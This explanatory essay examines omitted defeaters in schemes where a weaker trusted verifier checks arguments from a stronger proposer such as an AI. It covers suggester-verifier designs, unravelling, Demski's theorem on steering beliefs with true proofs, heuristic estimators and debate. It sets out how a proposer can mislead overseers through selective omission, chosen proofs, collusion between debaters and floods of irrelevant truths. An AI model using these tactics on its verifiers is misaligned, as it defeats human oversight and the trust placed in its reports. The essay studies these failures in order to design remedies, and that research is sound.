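# Counter-proposers, spot checks and verifier-side search as remedies for omitted defeaters

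## What is an omitted defeater, and why does checking the argument miss it?

An omitted defeater is a consideration that would overturn an argument's conclusion but that the party judging the argument never saw. The problem can arise whenever someone judges a proposal by reasons that a better-informed party selected, as when a regulator reads a drug company's file or an engineer approves code that an AI system wrote. AI safety researchers are particularly interested in it because one common plan for supervising very capable systems is to have them argue for their proposals while a weaker but trusted party checks the arguments. An argument made of true statements and sensible inferences will pass this check, but its conclusion may still be wrong because of something it left out.

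The proposer puts forward an action or claim with supporting arguments, and is usually the more powerful searcher. The verifier is the weaker party that must accept or reject the action or claim. A single selector is a lone proposer that decides which considerations the verifier sees.

The running example is a program that contains a subroutine A. A proposer urges the verifier to replace A with subroutine B because B is faster and passed 1,000 tests. Both reasons are true, but B fails when two requests arrive at the same time, and the verifier does not know this.

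### A strong proposer and a small checker

The division of labour between a clever, untrusted proposer and a simple, trusted verifier has a precise form in work on AI systems that rewrite their own code. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, set out what they called the suggester-verifier architecture. Their agent has a fallback policy, which assigns a default action to every observation. It also has a suggester, "intelligent but not fully trusted", which tries to beat the default. Given an observation o, the suggester must return an action a together with a formal proof that

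EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)),

where EU is the expected utility of taking an action after that observation. The agent checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a, and if the proof is invalid or missing, it takes the default. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, fitted the whole thing into three lines of pseudocode.

This design is attractive because nobody has to trust the suggester. A short program can check a proof line by line, even though finding a good action and a proof about it may take great ingenuity. As long as the theorems of the underlying logic are true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback, which can be as cautious as "do nothing". Fallenstein and Soares noted that this design is close to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving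 the rewrite worthwhile.

In a later paper, Fallenstein and Soares explained why an agent should ask for a proof about its new version instead of just predicting what that version will do. They argued that an agent able to predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason about the successor abstractly, and formal proof was the best model of abstract reasoning they had. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both worked, announced the paper in *New report* (2015).

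Machine learning research now uses this design. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) studies neural networks as both the trusted verifier, which has limited computing power, and the one or more powerful provers it does not trust. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), an agent that writes mathematical proofs can also edit its own code, including code next to the scoring. A fixed program therefore re-checks each final proof against the original task statement in Lean, a proof-checking language, without relying on the agent's reports of success. It also rejects commands that would let the agent swap in an unrelated theorem. These checks guard against forgery. None guards against the agent leaving something out, but proofs do not need that protection.

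### Why omission cannot spoil a proof

A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Adding premises doesn't change any of these lines, so if a set of premises Γ proves φ, then Γ together with any further premises Δ also proves φ. Logicians call this property monotonicity. New information can undermine a proof only by showing that a premise is false, and the premises are all written down for the verifier to examine. So the verifier can ignore whatever the suggester chose not to mention.

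This protection has a limit. The theorem is about EU as the programmers defined it, and in the suggester-verifier model that definition contains essentially everything the agent believes about its environment. If the programmers forgot that two requests can arrive together, B will still fail even if the proof that B beats A is flawless. But they made that mistake in the premises before the suggester started work, so the suggester might benefit from it but did not choose what the verifier would overlook.

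Requiring proof of safety rules out many safe policies, because only some safe policies are provably safe, as Soares (2014) observed in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*. Sometimes the obstacle is one of principle. Fallenstein and Soares showed that an agent reasoning in standard set theory cannot, by the natural argument, approve a successor that uses the same theory and the same architecture. The agent would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, which implies that the theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent refuses even obviously safe rewrites of itself. One of their partial repairs uses a hierarchy of theories, each able to prove that whatever the one below it proves is true, but an agent that starts at the seventh level can rewrite itself only seven times. They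 preferred another repair, which permits an indefinite series of rewrites but covers only statements of a restricted logical form.

More often the obstacle is the effort that proof requires. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers a rule that a system must attach a formal proof of safety to each action. Checking stays fast, but the system can no longer take safe, legitimate actions whose proofs exceed the permitted complexity. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) holds that the inefficiency that comes with logical certainty "prevents intelligent behavior". Kumar and Fallenstein estimated that a self-improving agent in Botworld, a toy grid of programmable robots, needed about four more person-years of work, building on more than 25 person-years of prerequisites.

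A cleverer proposer does not solve this problem. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, ran a program-repair agent 36,864 times in paired comparisons. Giving the agent counterexamples reduced the number of calls to the verifier but did not change which tasks the verifier could accept. Only a change in permissions allowed it to accept a new one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a more general limit. With no bound on the programs involved, no checking procedure that always finishes can both reject every non-improvement and never miss an available improvement. This is a worst case, because the proof uses a candidate program whose behaviour depends on the checker's own decision, and few subroutines behave that way. When evaluation is bounded and the proposals form a known, finite list, checking every proposal still works.

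A proof about subroutine B would require a formal model of every program that calls it, the hardware, and the traffic it will meet. Teams that swap subroutines rarely have such a model; they have timings and test results. Fallenstein, Soares and Kumar, who designed the suggester-verifier architecture, did not expect agents to rely on proofs alone either. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would act entirely on formal proofs, and Kumar and Fallenstein listed support for "non-proof-based reasoning" among the improvements still to make. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched results on when agents that maximise expected utility will preserve their own properties. It builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the self-trust obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities.

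Probability, however, is not monotonic. The chance that B is the better subroutine, given its speed and its 1,000 passes, may be 99%. Adding the fact about simultaneous requests may lower that chance to 1%, even though the speed and the passes have not changed. A verifier that accepts probabilistic support can consider far more proposals, but it loses the guarantee that facts it was not given cannot matter.

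### Two ways to defeat an argument

Philosophers call reasoning of this kind defeasible. H. L. A. Hart's work on law brought the word into philosophy in 1948, and AI researchers arrived at the same idea around 1980 and called it nonmonotonic logic. Most later work follows John Pollock's account. His *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of someone who has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Then she travels to Australia and sees a black one. She must give up the conclusion, but she has no reason to give up any premise, since every swan she saw earlier was white. By contrast, anyone who rejects the conclusion of a deductive argument must also reject a premise.

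A consideration that forces this sort of retreat is a defeater, and Pollock distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, as the black swan is. An undercutting defeater leaves the conclusion open but is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist named Herbert reports that not all swans are white, and then Simon, whom we know to be reliable, tells us that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark gives us no new reason to think that all swans are white, and Herbert may be right by accident, but his report no longer gives us much reason to believe that some swans aren't white.

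The subroutine example can have both kinds of defeater. B's failure when two requests arrive together is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think the replacement would make the program worse. If somebody had removed the failing tests before counting, that would be an undercutting defeater. B would still have passed 1,000 tests and might be good code, but the passes would be weak evidence of that.

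The verifier can check whether each statement is true and whether each inference is of a kind that normally deserves trust. An argument with an omitted defeater passes both checks, because a defeater need not falsify any premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* summarises Pollock's standard for a good conclusion as support from an ultimately undefeated argument, given all of one's evidence. If a single selector supplies all the verifier's evidence, the verifier can meet that standard and still approve the wrong subroutine.

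### When the defeater falls too

A further argument may defeat a defeater, and then the original argument stands again. Researchers call this reinstatement. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) formalizes it using a set of arguments and a relation recording which argument attacks which, and ignores the arguments' contents. An argument is acceptable relative to a set S if each of its attackers is attacked by an argument in S. A cautious reasoner can work out what to believe by starting with the empty set, adding every argument acceptable relative to it, and repeating with the enlarged set until nothing changes. For a finite collection of arguments, the result is what Dung called the grounded extension.

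Dung's example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first complains that the second's government blocks negotiation by refusing to recognise his. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then has the last word by answering that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify his own government's refusal.

The subroutine dispute can take the same shape:

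- p: B is faster and passed 1,000 tests, so the replacement is an improvement.
- d: B fails when two requests arrive together, so the replacement is not an improvement.
- q: A queue releases requests to this subroutine one at a time, so that failure cannot occur here.

Arguments p and d have opposite conclusions, so each attacks the other. Argument q attacks d, and nothing attacks q. Starting from the empty set, we can therefore add q first, and then p, because q attacks p's only attacker, d. The verifier should accept B.

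The rows vary what the verifier sees. In the last row, u is the undercutting argument that somebody removed the failing tests. It attacks p, and p does not attack it.

| Arguments the verifier sees | Grounded extension | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| p | p | Accept B |
| p, d | empty | Keep A |
| p, d, q | p, q | Accept B |
| p, u | u | Keep A |

(One might object that a known failure outweighs a good test record, so that d attacks p and not the reverse. The second row then contains d instead of nothing, and the verifier keeps A all the same.)

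Every row applies the rule correctly. The decision changes because the set of arguments changes. Dung's definitions take that set as given, so a verifier with only the first row's arguments cannot use them to tell that d exists. The table also shows that omission can cause a good proposal to be rejected. A verifier that is told about the simultaneous requests but not about the queue will reject a subroutine it should have accepted. A remedy that only brings in objections, and never the answers to them, would therefore replace some wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

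### Three ways for the verifier to go wrong

From here on, suppose that there is no queue. Suppose also that 200 considerations might bear on the choice between A and B, and that exactly one is decisive, namely the failure on simultaneous requests. The proposer mentions two of the 200, the speed and the tests. The verifier times both subroutines and reruns all 1,000 tests, and the claims hold up. It could repeat this work every day for a year and learn nothing about the other 198. Nor does it matter for this purpose whether the proposer hid the decisive fact or never found it, since the verifier reads the same two sentences either way. (A suspicious verifier might draw a conclusion from the proposer's silence, but that is an inference about the proposer and not a check of the argument.)

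An omitted defeater differs from two other failures that also end with the verifier approving B. In the first, the proposer states a falsehood, for instance that B passed 1,000 tests when it passed 940. The verifier can check that claim because it was stated, and rerunning the tests exposes the error. In the second, which researchers call an obfuscated argument, the proposer argues over several hundred steps that B handles every pattern of requests correctly, with the error spread so thinly through the steps that nobody can feasibly locate it.

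An omitted defeater is nearly the reverse of an obfuscated argument. The objection to B fits in one sentence, and the verifier could confirm it by sending two requests at once, but first someone has to state the objection or the verifier has to find it some other way. With an obfuscated argument, the verifier already has all the material, yet even an honest critic who is sure that something is wrong cannot locate the error.

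Three remedies for omission avoid relying on a single party to choose what the verifier sees. A counter-proposer is a second proposer, rewarded for making the verifier reject the first proposal or prefer another, so it has a motive to bring up the simultaneous requests. In a spot check, the verifier picks part of the argument or evidence at random and examines it, so the proposer cannot steer it towards the sound parts. In a verifier-side search, the verifier starts and directs its own search for defeaters beyond the material the proposer supplied.

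## Can a suspicious verifier manage with one proposer?

According to an argument from economics, a verifier may not need a second proposer, random checks or a search of its own, all of which take time and money. If the verifier knows that the proposer is choosing what to show, it can treat silence as a sign of unfavourable information. A proposer that expects this does better to disclose what it knows. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, about sellers and buyers. Economists call the result unravelling.

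### How silence gives away a bad score

Suppose a test laboratory grades subroutine B from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely beforehand, and only the proposer receives the certificate. The proposer can show the certificate or withhold it, but cannot forge one. It wants the verifier's estimate of the score to be as high as possible.

A naive verifier treats silence as uninformative and estimates the average score, 3. The proposer then shows a 4 or a 5 and withholds anything lower. Over the five cases, the verifier's estimates average 3.6, although the true scores average 3.

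A suspicious verifier takes the reasoning further. The proposer would have shown a 4 or a 5, so silence must mean 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. But a proposer holding a 3 does better to show it. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a proposer holding a 2 shows it as well. Silence now means 1. The verifier therefore learns the score in every case from a single self-interested proposer, without searching for itself.

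Vague statements don't help the proposer either. If the proposer proves only that B scored "at least 3", the verifier can infer that it would have reported a 4 or a 5, and treat the score as 3.

The argument applies directly to some omitted defeaters. Suppose the verifier knows that the laboratory always tests simultaneous requests, and the proposer reports that B passed 1,000 other tests but omits that result. The verifier should then assume that B failed the test, so the proposer gains nothing by omitting the result.

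### What the verifier has to know

Unravelling requires the verifier to know what the proposer could have disclosed. In the example there is one certificate with one number on it, so its absence is obvious. When 200 considerations might bear on the choice between A and B, nothing shows the verifier that simultaneous requests have been left out. The verifier can ask whether there is anything else, but it can't check the answer "no". Regulators use standard forms for this reason, because a blank box is easy to see, but a form covers only the questions that somebody thought to print on it.

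The verifier must also know which way the proposer wants to push it. Suppose that half of all proposers want B adopted, half want it rejected, and the verifier cannot tell them apart. B's friends show a 4 or a 5 and hide a 1 or a 2, while its enemies do the opposite. Silence is then as likely to conceal a good score as a bad one. The verifier's estimate stays at 3 and nothing unravels. (Milgrom and John Roberts later showed that competition between interested parties can replace some of this knowledge.)

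Finally, the verifier must know that the proposer has the information. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in 1985, and the result changes a lot. Take 100 cases in which the proposer has a 50% chance of holding a certificate. In 50 cases it has none, and B's score averages 3. The other 50 cases divide into ten for each score. If proposers hide 1s and 2s, the verifier meets silence in 70 cases, and the average score in them is 180/70, or about 2.57. A proposer holding a 3 still gains by showing it, but one holding a 2 now gains by hiding among the proposers that found nothing. The same calculation for other chances gives:

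| Chance that the proposer has the score | Scores it gains by hiding | Verifier's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.57 |
| 10% | 1 and 2 | 2.94 |

If the existing subroutine A rates 2.5 and the verifier picks the subroutine with the higher expected score, it accepts B after silence in the 50% row, including in the ten cases where the proposer knows that B scored 1. In the 90% row it rejects B after silence, even when an honest proposer looked and found nothing, though B averages 3 in those cases. The verifier's estimates are already correct on average in every row, so it needs more information to do better and can't improve by thinking harder about the silence.

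A proposer that searches more thoroughly therefore has more to hide, but its silence is also more informative to a verifier that knows how thorough the search was.

### Discounting what the proposer does show

A verifier can also be suspicious of the evidence it receives. The Alignment Forum's entry *filtered evidence* defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. He may say only true things, but he can leave out some of what he knows. Does this let him change the buyer's confidence however he likes?

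A verifier with only one proposer need not be misled if it has a model of how the proposer selects arguments. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* treats each argument as a random draw from a bell curve whose centre the listener is trying to estimate. A draw below the current estimate ordinarily lowers it, but when the listener allows for someone having censored the draws, a low draw can correctly raise it. The subroutine dispute could easily produce the reverse. Suppose the verifier expected B to be 5% faster, and the proposer, having run ten benchmarks, shows the one on which B did best, a gain of 1%. The result favours B, but the verifier should lower its estimate of B because the other nine results must be no better.

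The verifier can make this correction only if it knows that there were ten benchmarks and that the proposer chose the best one. If there was only one benchmark, a 1% gain means something else.

### Misleading a reasoner with true proofs

So far we have assumed that the verifier lacks some facts but reasons perfectly. Real verifiers do not reason perfectly, and one may already have source code that determines whether B fails on simultaneous requests without having worked out the answer. We can model such a verifier as a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as the proposer shows it proofs. Leaving something out cannot make a valid proof invalid, but it can still distort the verifier's probabilities for statements that the proofs do not settle.

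Abram Demski proved that the distortion has no limit for a large class of reasoners. The simplest version, whose proof is mainly Scott Garrabrant's, concerns probabilities over the statements of Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers whose language can describe what programs do. It makes four assumptions:

- A computer can calculate the probabilities.
- They obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not".
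- No theorem of PA has probability zero.
- On seeing a proof, the reasoner conditions on the theorem in the usual Bayesian way.

Then for any statement x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, someone who chooses which theorems to prove can drive the probability of x as low or as high as they like without saying anything false.

The proof starts with a theorem t that the reasoner finds doubtful if x is true, meaning that P(t | x) ≤ 1/2. Such a theorem must exist, because otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every refutable statement would have a probability below 1/2, since its negation is a theorem. Comparing P(s | x) with 1/2 for any statement s would then be a mechanical test that separates theorems from refutable statements, and logicians have proved that no such test exists.

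The proposer now proves "x implies t". This is a theorem whatever the truth about x, because t is a theorem on its own. The only possibilities it rules out are those where x is true and t is false. So x loses at least half of its probability while not-x loses none:

P(x and t) / P(not x) ≤ ½ × P(x) / P(not x).

The odds on x have at least halved. The updated probabilities still meet the assumptions, so the proposer can repeat this with another theorem. To raise the odds on x instead, it proves theorems of the form "not-x implies t".

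Let x be the statement that B fails when two requests arrive together, and let 100 equally likely scenarios represent the verifier's beliefs. In 50 of them, x is true. An unrelated arithmetical theorem t, which the verifier has not seen proved, holds in half of the scenarios where x is true and half of those where x is false. A proof of "x implies t" eliminates the 25 scenarios where x is true and t is false. Now x is true in 25 of the remaining 75, so its probability has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. Doing the same with more theorems of the same strength lowers it to 1/5, then 1/9, and to 1/1025 after ten theorems in total, and this can happen even if B does fail.

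The trick in this example works because the proposer leaves out a proof of t, which it could have given. With that proof, the verifier would have deleted every scenario without t, leaving 25 with x and 25 without, and the probability of x would have returned to 1/2. By showing only "x implies t", the proposer makes t look like an extra condition that x must meet. Demski compared this to learning that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds the paradox hard to believe may come to trust the axiom less.

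Two obvious defences fail. A verifier can't protect itself by conditioning on the fact that a statement is provable instead of on the statement itself, because Demski proved a similar theorem for reasoners that do this. He also showed that a verifier with far more computing power can't protect itself by forecasting the proposer's sequence, even when the proposer simply goes through every theorem in a predictable order. A verifier that proves the theorems first, in its own order, can't be misled by the proposer, but Demski's main concern was that a reasoner's own order of proofs might mislead it in the same way.

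A proof or refutation of x itself would end the manipulation, but this is little help if the verifier has to decide about B before anyone finds one.

### A prior that resists, up to a point

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's way around the theorem. His reasoner assumes that someone is reading out an endless list of statements, each drawn at random from a fixed distribution μ that gives every statement a positive chance. If a draw contradicts the earlier ones by the rules of "and", "or" and "not" alone, the reader discards it and draws again. The probability of x is the probability that x appears somewhere on the list. When the proposer proves a theorem, the reasoner conditions on that theorem being the next item on the list, not just on its being true.

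However many theorems the proposer has proved, an unsettled x could still come next, so its probability cannot fall below μ(x). Its negation could also come next, so the probability cannot rise above 1 − μ(not x). Another good property of Eisenstat's prior is that the reasoner's probabilities converge as the proofs continue, and their limits depend only on which statements the proposer eventually proves, not on their order.

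The guarantee is limited because the values of μ must add up to 1. Fewer than 100 statements can have a μ above 1%, so the guarantee can keep fewer than 50 questions between 1% and 99%. Critics of the prior pointed out that for any margin, however small, the guarantee protects only finitely many statements. Arithmetic contains endless families of statements that differ only in a number, and it seems arbitrary to protect a few members of a family and not the rest. Defenders answered that the probabilities still come from a consistent picture of the possible lists, and that they converge. Both sides are right, but the objection matters more to a verifier with a deadline, because convergence doesn't limit what it will believe when it decides. Even with a floor of 1%, a verifier that demands 95% confidence can approve a bad subroutine.

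Eisenstat's reasoner also never becomes suspicious. Even after a long run of theorems that all count against x, it still expects the next statement to come from μ, as if nobody were selecting the statements. It resists manipulation because it never revises this expectation, and it never learns how the proposer chooses.

### Why learning the proposer's habits is hard

The natural improvement would be a reasoner that studies what the proposer tends to say and corrects for it. In 2020 Demski argued that no computable reasoner can do this in full generality. Suppose the reasoner believes whatever the proposer states and will consider any computable pattern in what the proposer will say. The proposer starts reciting theorems of Peano arithmetic. One hypothesis is that it will eventually recite every theorem and nothing else. This hypothesis makes sharp predictions, so after enough of them succeed,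 the reasoner may give it a probability above 50%.

The listener must then think it more than 50% likely that the speaker will eventually state any given theorem. Because it trusts the speaker, it must also give each theorem a probability above 50%, and so give every refutable statement a probability below 50%. Its probabilities would then provide a mechanical test for separating theorems from refutable statements, and no such test exists. So a computable listener must give up its trust in the speaker, its openness to every pattern, or the coherence of its beliefs.

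A critic replied that this has little to do with filtered evidence. The critic argued that the problem comes from asking a limited reasoner to foresee everything an endless computation will output, and that it would arise whether or not the speaker was honest. Demski largely accepted the point, and said it would have been better to frame the argument as a negative result about giving Eisenstat's prior a richer ability to learn. Under either framing, the argument bears on unravelling, which requires the verifier to work out what the proposer would have said in other circumstances. That is easy with five possible scores, but when the supply of possible proofs is unlimited, no computable verifier can do it for every pattern a proposer might follow.

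### Selected arguments that fall short of proof

Most arguments about a program are not proofs, and the selection problem is worse for them. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for a program that could weigh such arguments as rigorously as a proof checker checks proofs. Their hypothetical "heuristic estimator" takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. Its central rule is to treat two things as independent until an argument shows they are related.

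Their example is counting pairs of primes. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N, which is within about 30% of the figure mathematicians now expect. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for pairs x and x + 1, but the estimate drops to a single pair, 2 and 3, once someone points out that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The estimator does not account for this defeater until someone states it, even though stating it takes only one sentence.

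Christiano and colleagues did not expect even a good estimator to get closer to the truth with every valid argument. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, with no reason to favour either value. The best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the guess to 1, but if B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has made the guess worse. An adversary can do this on purpose. Suppose 200 considerations each count one point for or against a claim, with 100 on each side, and the estimator assumes that the ones it has not seen average zero. A proposer that presents only the 100 favourable ones moves the estimated total to 100, when the true total is 0. If coin flips had decided the 200 points, a total that high would be about seven standard deviations from the mean.

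Knowing limits on the answer does not help in general. Christiano and colleagues constructed a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but for which selected arguments can swing the estimate from one end to the other forever. Adding an opponent does not always help either. Suppose that 100 considerations count +2 and 200 count −1, so that they cancel. If two debaters alternate, presenting one consideration per turn, the estimate is +100 after each has had 100 turns, because every favourable argument counts twice as much as a reply. The favourable arguments then run out, and the remaining objections bring the estimate back to zero. In the paper's infinite series, the favourable arguments never run out and the estimate grows without limit.

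They concluded that an estimator needs beliefs about how the arguments were selected. If it knows that a proposer chose the most persuasive argument available, it should take into account that the proposer found nothing stronger. An estimator that makes no assumptions about selection cannot do this. They thought the failures were probably confined to "poorly behaved" quantities, but acknowledged that the same problem in ordinary quantities would call their whole project into question.

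The problem was still open two years later. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) start from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The naive verifier of certificates breaks this principle because it could predict that dealing with the proposer will raise its average estimate from 3 to 3.6. The researchers tried to formalize the principle in two ways, one based on the estimator's own expectations and the other on its average error over many problems, but were satisfied with neither.

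They also listed selected arguments as a separate challenge. If an argument computes all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones, the estimator might return the total of the positive terms, or it might be required to detect the selection. They did not settle which. If it returns the total, they would want a measure that marks the argument as poor. One candidate is surprise accounting, which counts every computation in an argument against it and so favours short explanations over long lists of terms. That would help someone searching for good arguments to give the estimator, but they say it would not stop a selected argument from skewing the estimate.

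## When does an opposed second proposer reveal what the first left out?

A verifier that hears from only one proposer has to infer what that proposer left out, but a second party with the opposite interest can point it out. Courts rely on this when they hear both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and researchers who propose having two AI systems debate before a human judge hope for the same effect. Economists have worked out when two opposed parties will tell a decision maker everything it needs, and have tested the theory in laboratory experiments with students.

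### Critics and counter-proposers

The second party can be either a critic or a counter-proposer. A critic attacks the proposal and earns its reward when the verifier rejects it. A counter-proposer can do the same, or it can win by offering an alternative that the verifier prefers.

The difference matters when the first proposer has left out an option. Suppose that B handles every pattern of requests and is faster than A, but a third subroutine, C, is faster still. A critic has no sound objection to replacing A with B. If the verifier can only adopt B or keep A, the critic also gains nothing by mentioning C, so it must concede or look for a misleading objection. A counter-proposer wins by proposing C. C is then a defeater for "we should adopt B", even though B is better than A.

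A counter-proposer will play down C's faults, just as the first proposer played down B's. The first proposer therefore needs a reason to expose them. One way to provide it is to divide 100 points between the two:

| Verifier's decision | First proposer | Counter-proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt B | 100 | 0 |
| Keep A | 50 | 50 |
| Adopt C | 0 | 100 |

The two parties rank the three outcomes in opposite orders, so whenever the verifier is about to choose wrongly, one of them gains by correcting it. If the verifier is about to adopt B when C is best, the counter-proposer gains 100 points by showing that C is better. If the verifier is about to adopt C when A is best, the first proposer gains 50 points by showing that A is better.

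### Why opposed parties tell the verifier everything

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In its model, a decision maker hears from one or more parties who care about the decision and know things the decision maker does not. The parties' statements are verifiable, so they can omit facts or be vague, but they can't lie undetected.

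They found that competition may be unnecessary if the verifier is strategically sophisticated and knows both which facts could matter and what the parties want. This is the unravelling we saw with the test certificates. If the verifier lacks that sophistication or knowledge, adding parties is not generally enough. Two proposers who both want to get rid of A will leave out the same fact, so a verifier that takes them at their word learns nothing more about it from the second.

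Competition works much better when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the condition as requiring that, in each state (a complete description of the relevant facts), some party wants that state to be known.

Let x be the true state, and let d*(x) be the decision the verifier would make if it knew x. Suppose the verifier is about to make some other decision, d. If some party prefers d*(x) to d, that party can prove x, and the verifier will switch to d*(x). The other parties can't prevent this, because they can't refute a true claim. So the verifier can't choose d in equilibrium, where no party can gain by changing only its own behaviour. If for every x and every wrong d some party prefers d*(x) to d, the verifier must choose d*(x) in any equilibrium.

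Suppose the verifier is choosing between A and B, and a critic or counter-proposer wins if A stays. If B fails on simultaneous requests, the opponent says so and the verifier keeps A. If a queue prevents that failure, the first proposer points this out in reply and the verifier adopts B. The verifier only needs to recognise a decisive fact when somebody states it, without having a list of 200 considerations or interpreting anyone's silence. Milgrom and Roberts argued that opposed interests can therefore reduce, or even eliminate, the verifier's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication.

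Milgrom and Roberts found the same benefit when the decision maker wants to advance the parties' welfare. Suppose a manager wants to choose the subroutine that brings the greatest total benefit to two teams. If she is about to choose one with a smaller total, at least one team must be getting less than it would from the best subroutine. That team has a reason to speak up, even though the teams are not opponents. In other settings, they concluded, only competition combined with sophisticated scepticism is enough.

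### What the opponent has to know

The argument assumes that the party that would benefit from revealing x can prove it. An opponent that hasn't considered simultaneous requests can't bring them up, however much it would gain by doing so. Two programs that learned to code from the same material might easily overlook the same fault.

The evidence may also be split between the parties. Suppose B fails only because of two facts together: requests sometimes arrive at the same moment, and B keeps its working data in one shared place. The counter-proposer knows the first fact and the first proposer knows the second. Neither fact is alarming alone, so the first proposer has no reason to mention the shared data, and the defeater stays hidden even though the two parties together know all of it.

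Proposers whose interests don't conflict may still withhold evidence when each can reveal only part of it. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe several firms that would all like the public to know two facts. Each firm can reveal only one of them, and all the firms prefer an ignorant public to a half-informed one. Silence is an equilibrium because a firm that spoke while the others stayed silent would be worse off. A single firm able to reveal both facts would do so.

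Disclosure must also take little enough effort that the reward is worth it, and the verifier must be able to take in everything it hears. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that their model implicitly assumes the latter, since no party in it can obscure another's information with useless messages. A real proposer could answer the one sentence about simultaneous requests with 10,000 true sentences about memory use, and a tired verifier might miss the sentence about requests.

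### When both parties gain from silence

Even two parties with complete evidence will keep quiet if they share a large enough stake in the wrong decision. Suppose that C has the same fault as B, so the verifier should keep A, and that both proposers know this. They work for one contractor, who gives each of them a bonus of 60 points whenever a new subroutine goes in, no matter who proposed it. With the earlier rewards, this gives:

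| Verifier's decision | First proposer | Counter-proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt B | 160 | 60 |
| Keep A | 50 | 50 |
| Adopt C | 60 | 160 |

The verifier has not considered simultaneous requests. It knows only that B is the fastest of the three, so it is about to adopt B. If the counter-proposer mentions simultaneous requests, the verifier will test both new subroutines, find the fault in each and keep A. The counter-proposer's reward would then fall from 60 to 50, and the first proposer's from 160 to 50, so neither mentions the fault. They may still argue fiercely about speed, and the verifier may believe it has heard both sides.

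With a bonus of 40, the counter-proposer would receive 40 by staying silent and 50 by speaking, so it would speak. "Sufficiently opposed" in this example therefore means a shared bonus below 50. A similar problem could arise without any bonus if the designer rewarded each proposer only when its own subroutine won. A counter-proposer would then earn nothing by exposing a fault that C shares. Giving it some reward when the verifier keeps A provides a reason to act as a critic as well.

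An outside critic with no share in the bonus would also reveal what the two proposers left out. A sophisticated verifier that already knew to ask about simultaneous requests might uncover it too, since it could treat two evasive answers as an admission. Milgrom and Roberts recommended this combination of competition and scepticism for parties whose interests are not opposed enough.

Aköz and Samsonov treat such arrangements as a bargaining problem in *Information agreements*. Several parties must agree on what a decision maker will learn, and if they can't, it receives a fixed amount of information, which may be everything or nothing. In an earlier version, Akoz and Samsonov (2023) showed that a deal benefiting everyone exists if, for every coalition of a certain size, the decision maker could hold some belief that gives the members enough surplus. In our example, the belief that B is sound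 is good for both proposers. Without the bonus, their rewards always add up to 100, so one can gain from a deal only at the other's expense.

Competition leads to full revelation when the parties' interests are exactly opposed and they have a rich enough choice of signals. With less than complete opposition, *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024) found equilibria that the parties collectively preferred to revealing everything. These were local equilibria, in which no party can gain by changing its behaviour slightly, and the search for them used a neural network to approximate the parties' payoffs.

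The parties may keep quiet about each other's faults even without a deal. Suppose B and C have different faults, and each proposer knows the other's. If the first proposer exposes C, the counter-proposer can retaliate by exposing B. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when parties speak in turn, each may withhold something it wants the decision maker to know because it expects that disclosing it would prompt disclosures it does not want. Giving everyone another chance to speak does not always solve this, since they can also use the extra turns to retaliate.

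### When a second party reduces information

In the cases so far, a second party has at worst added nothing. Gentzkow and Kamenica showed that competition can leave a decision maker with less information than collusion would. In their model, the parties choose which tests to run before anyone knows the results. The results are public, so a party can avoid a test that might go against it but can't hide the result of one it runs.

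Their example has two companies, each selling a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The cautious half buys the better-looking drug only if its chance of working well is above 50%. Each company can stay silent or publish a test that tells every patient whether its own drug will work well for them.

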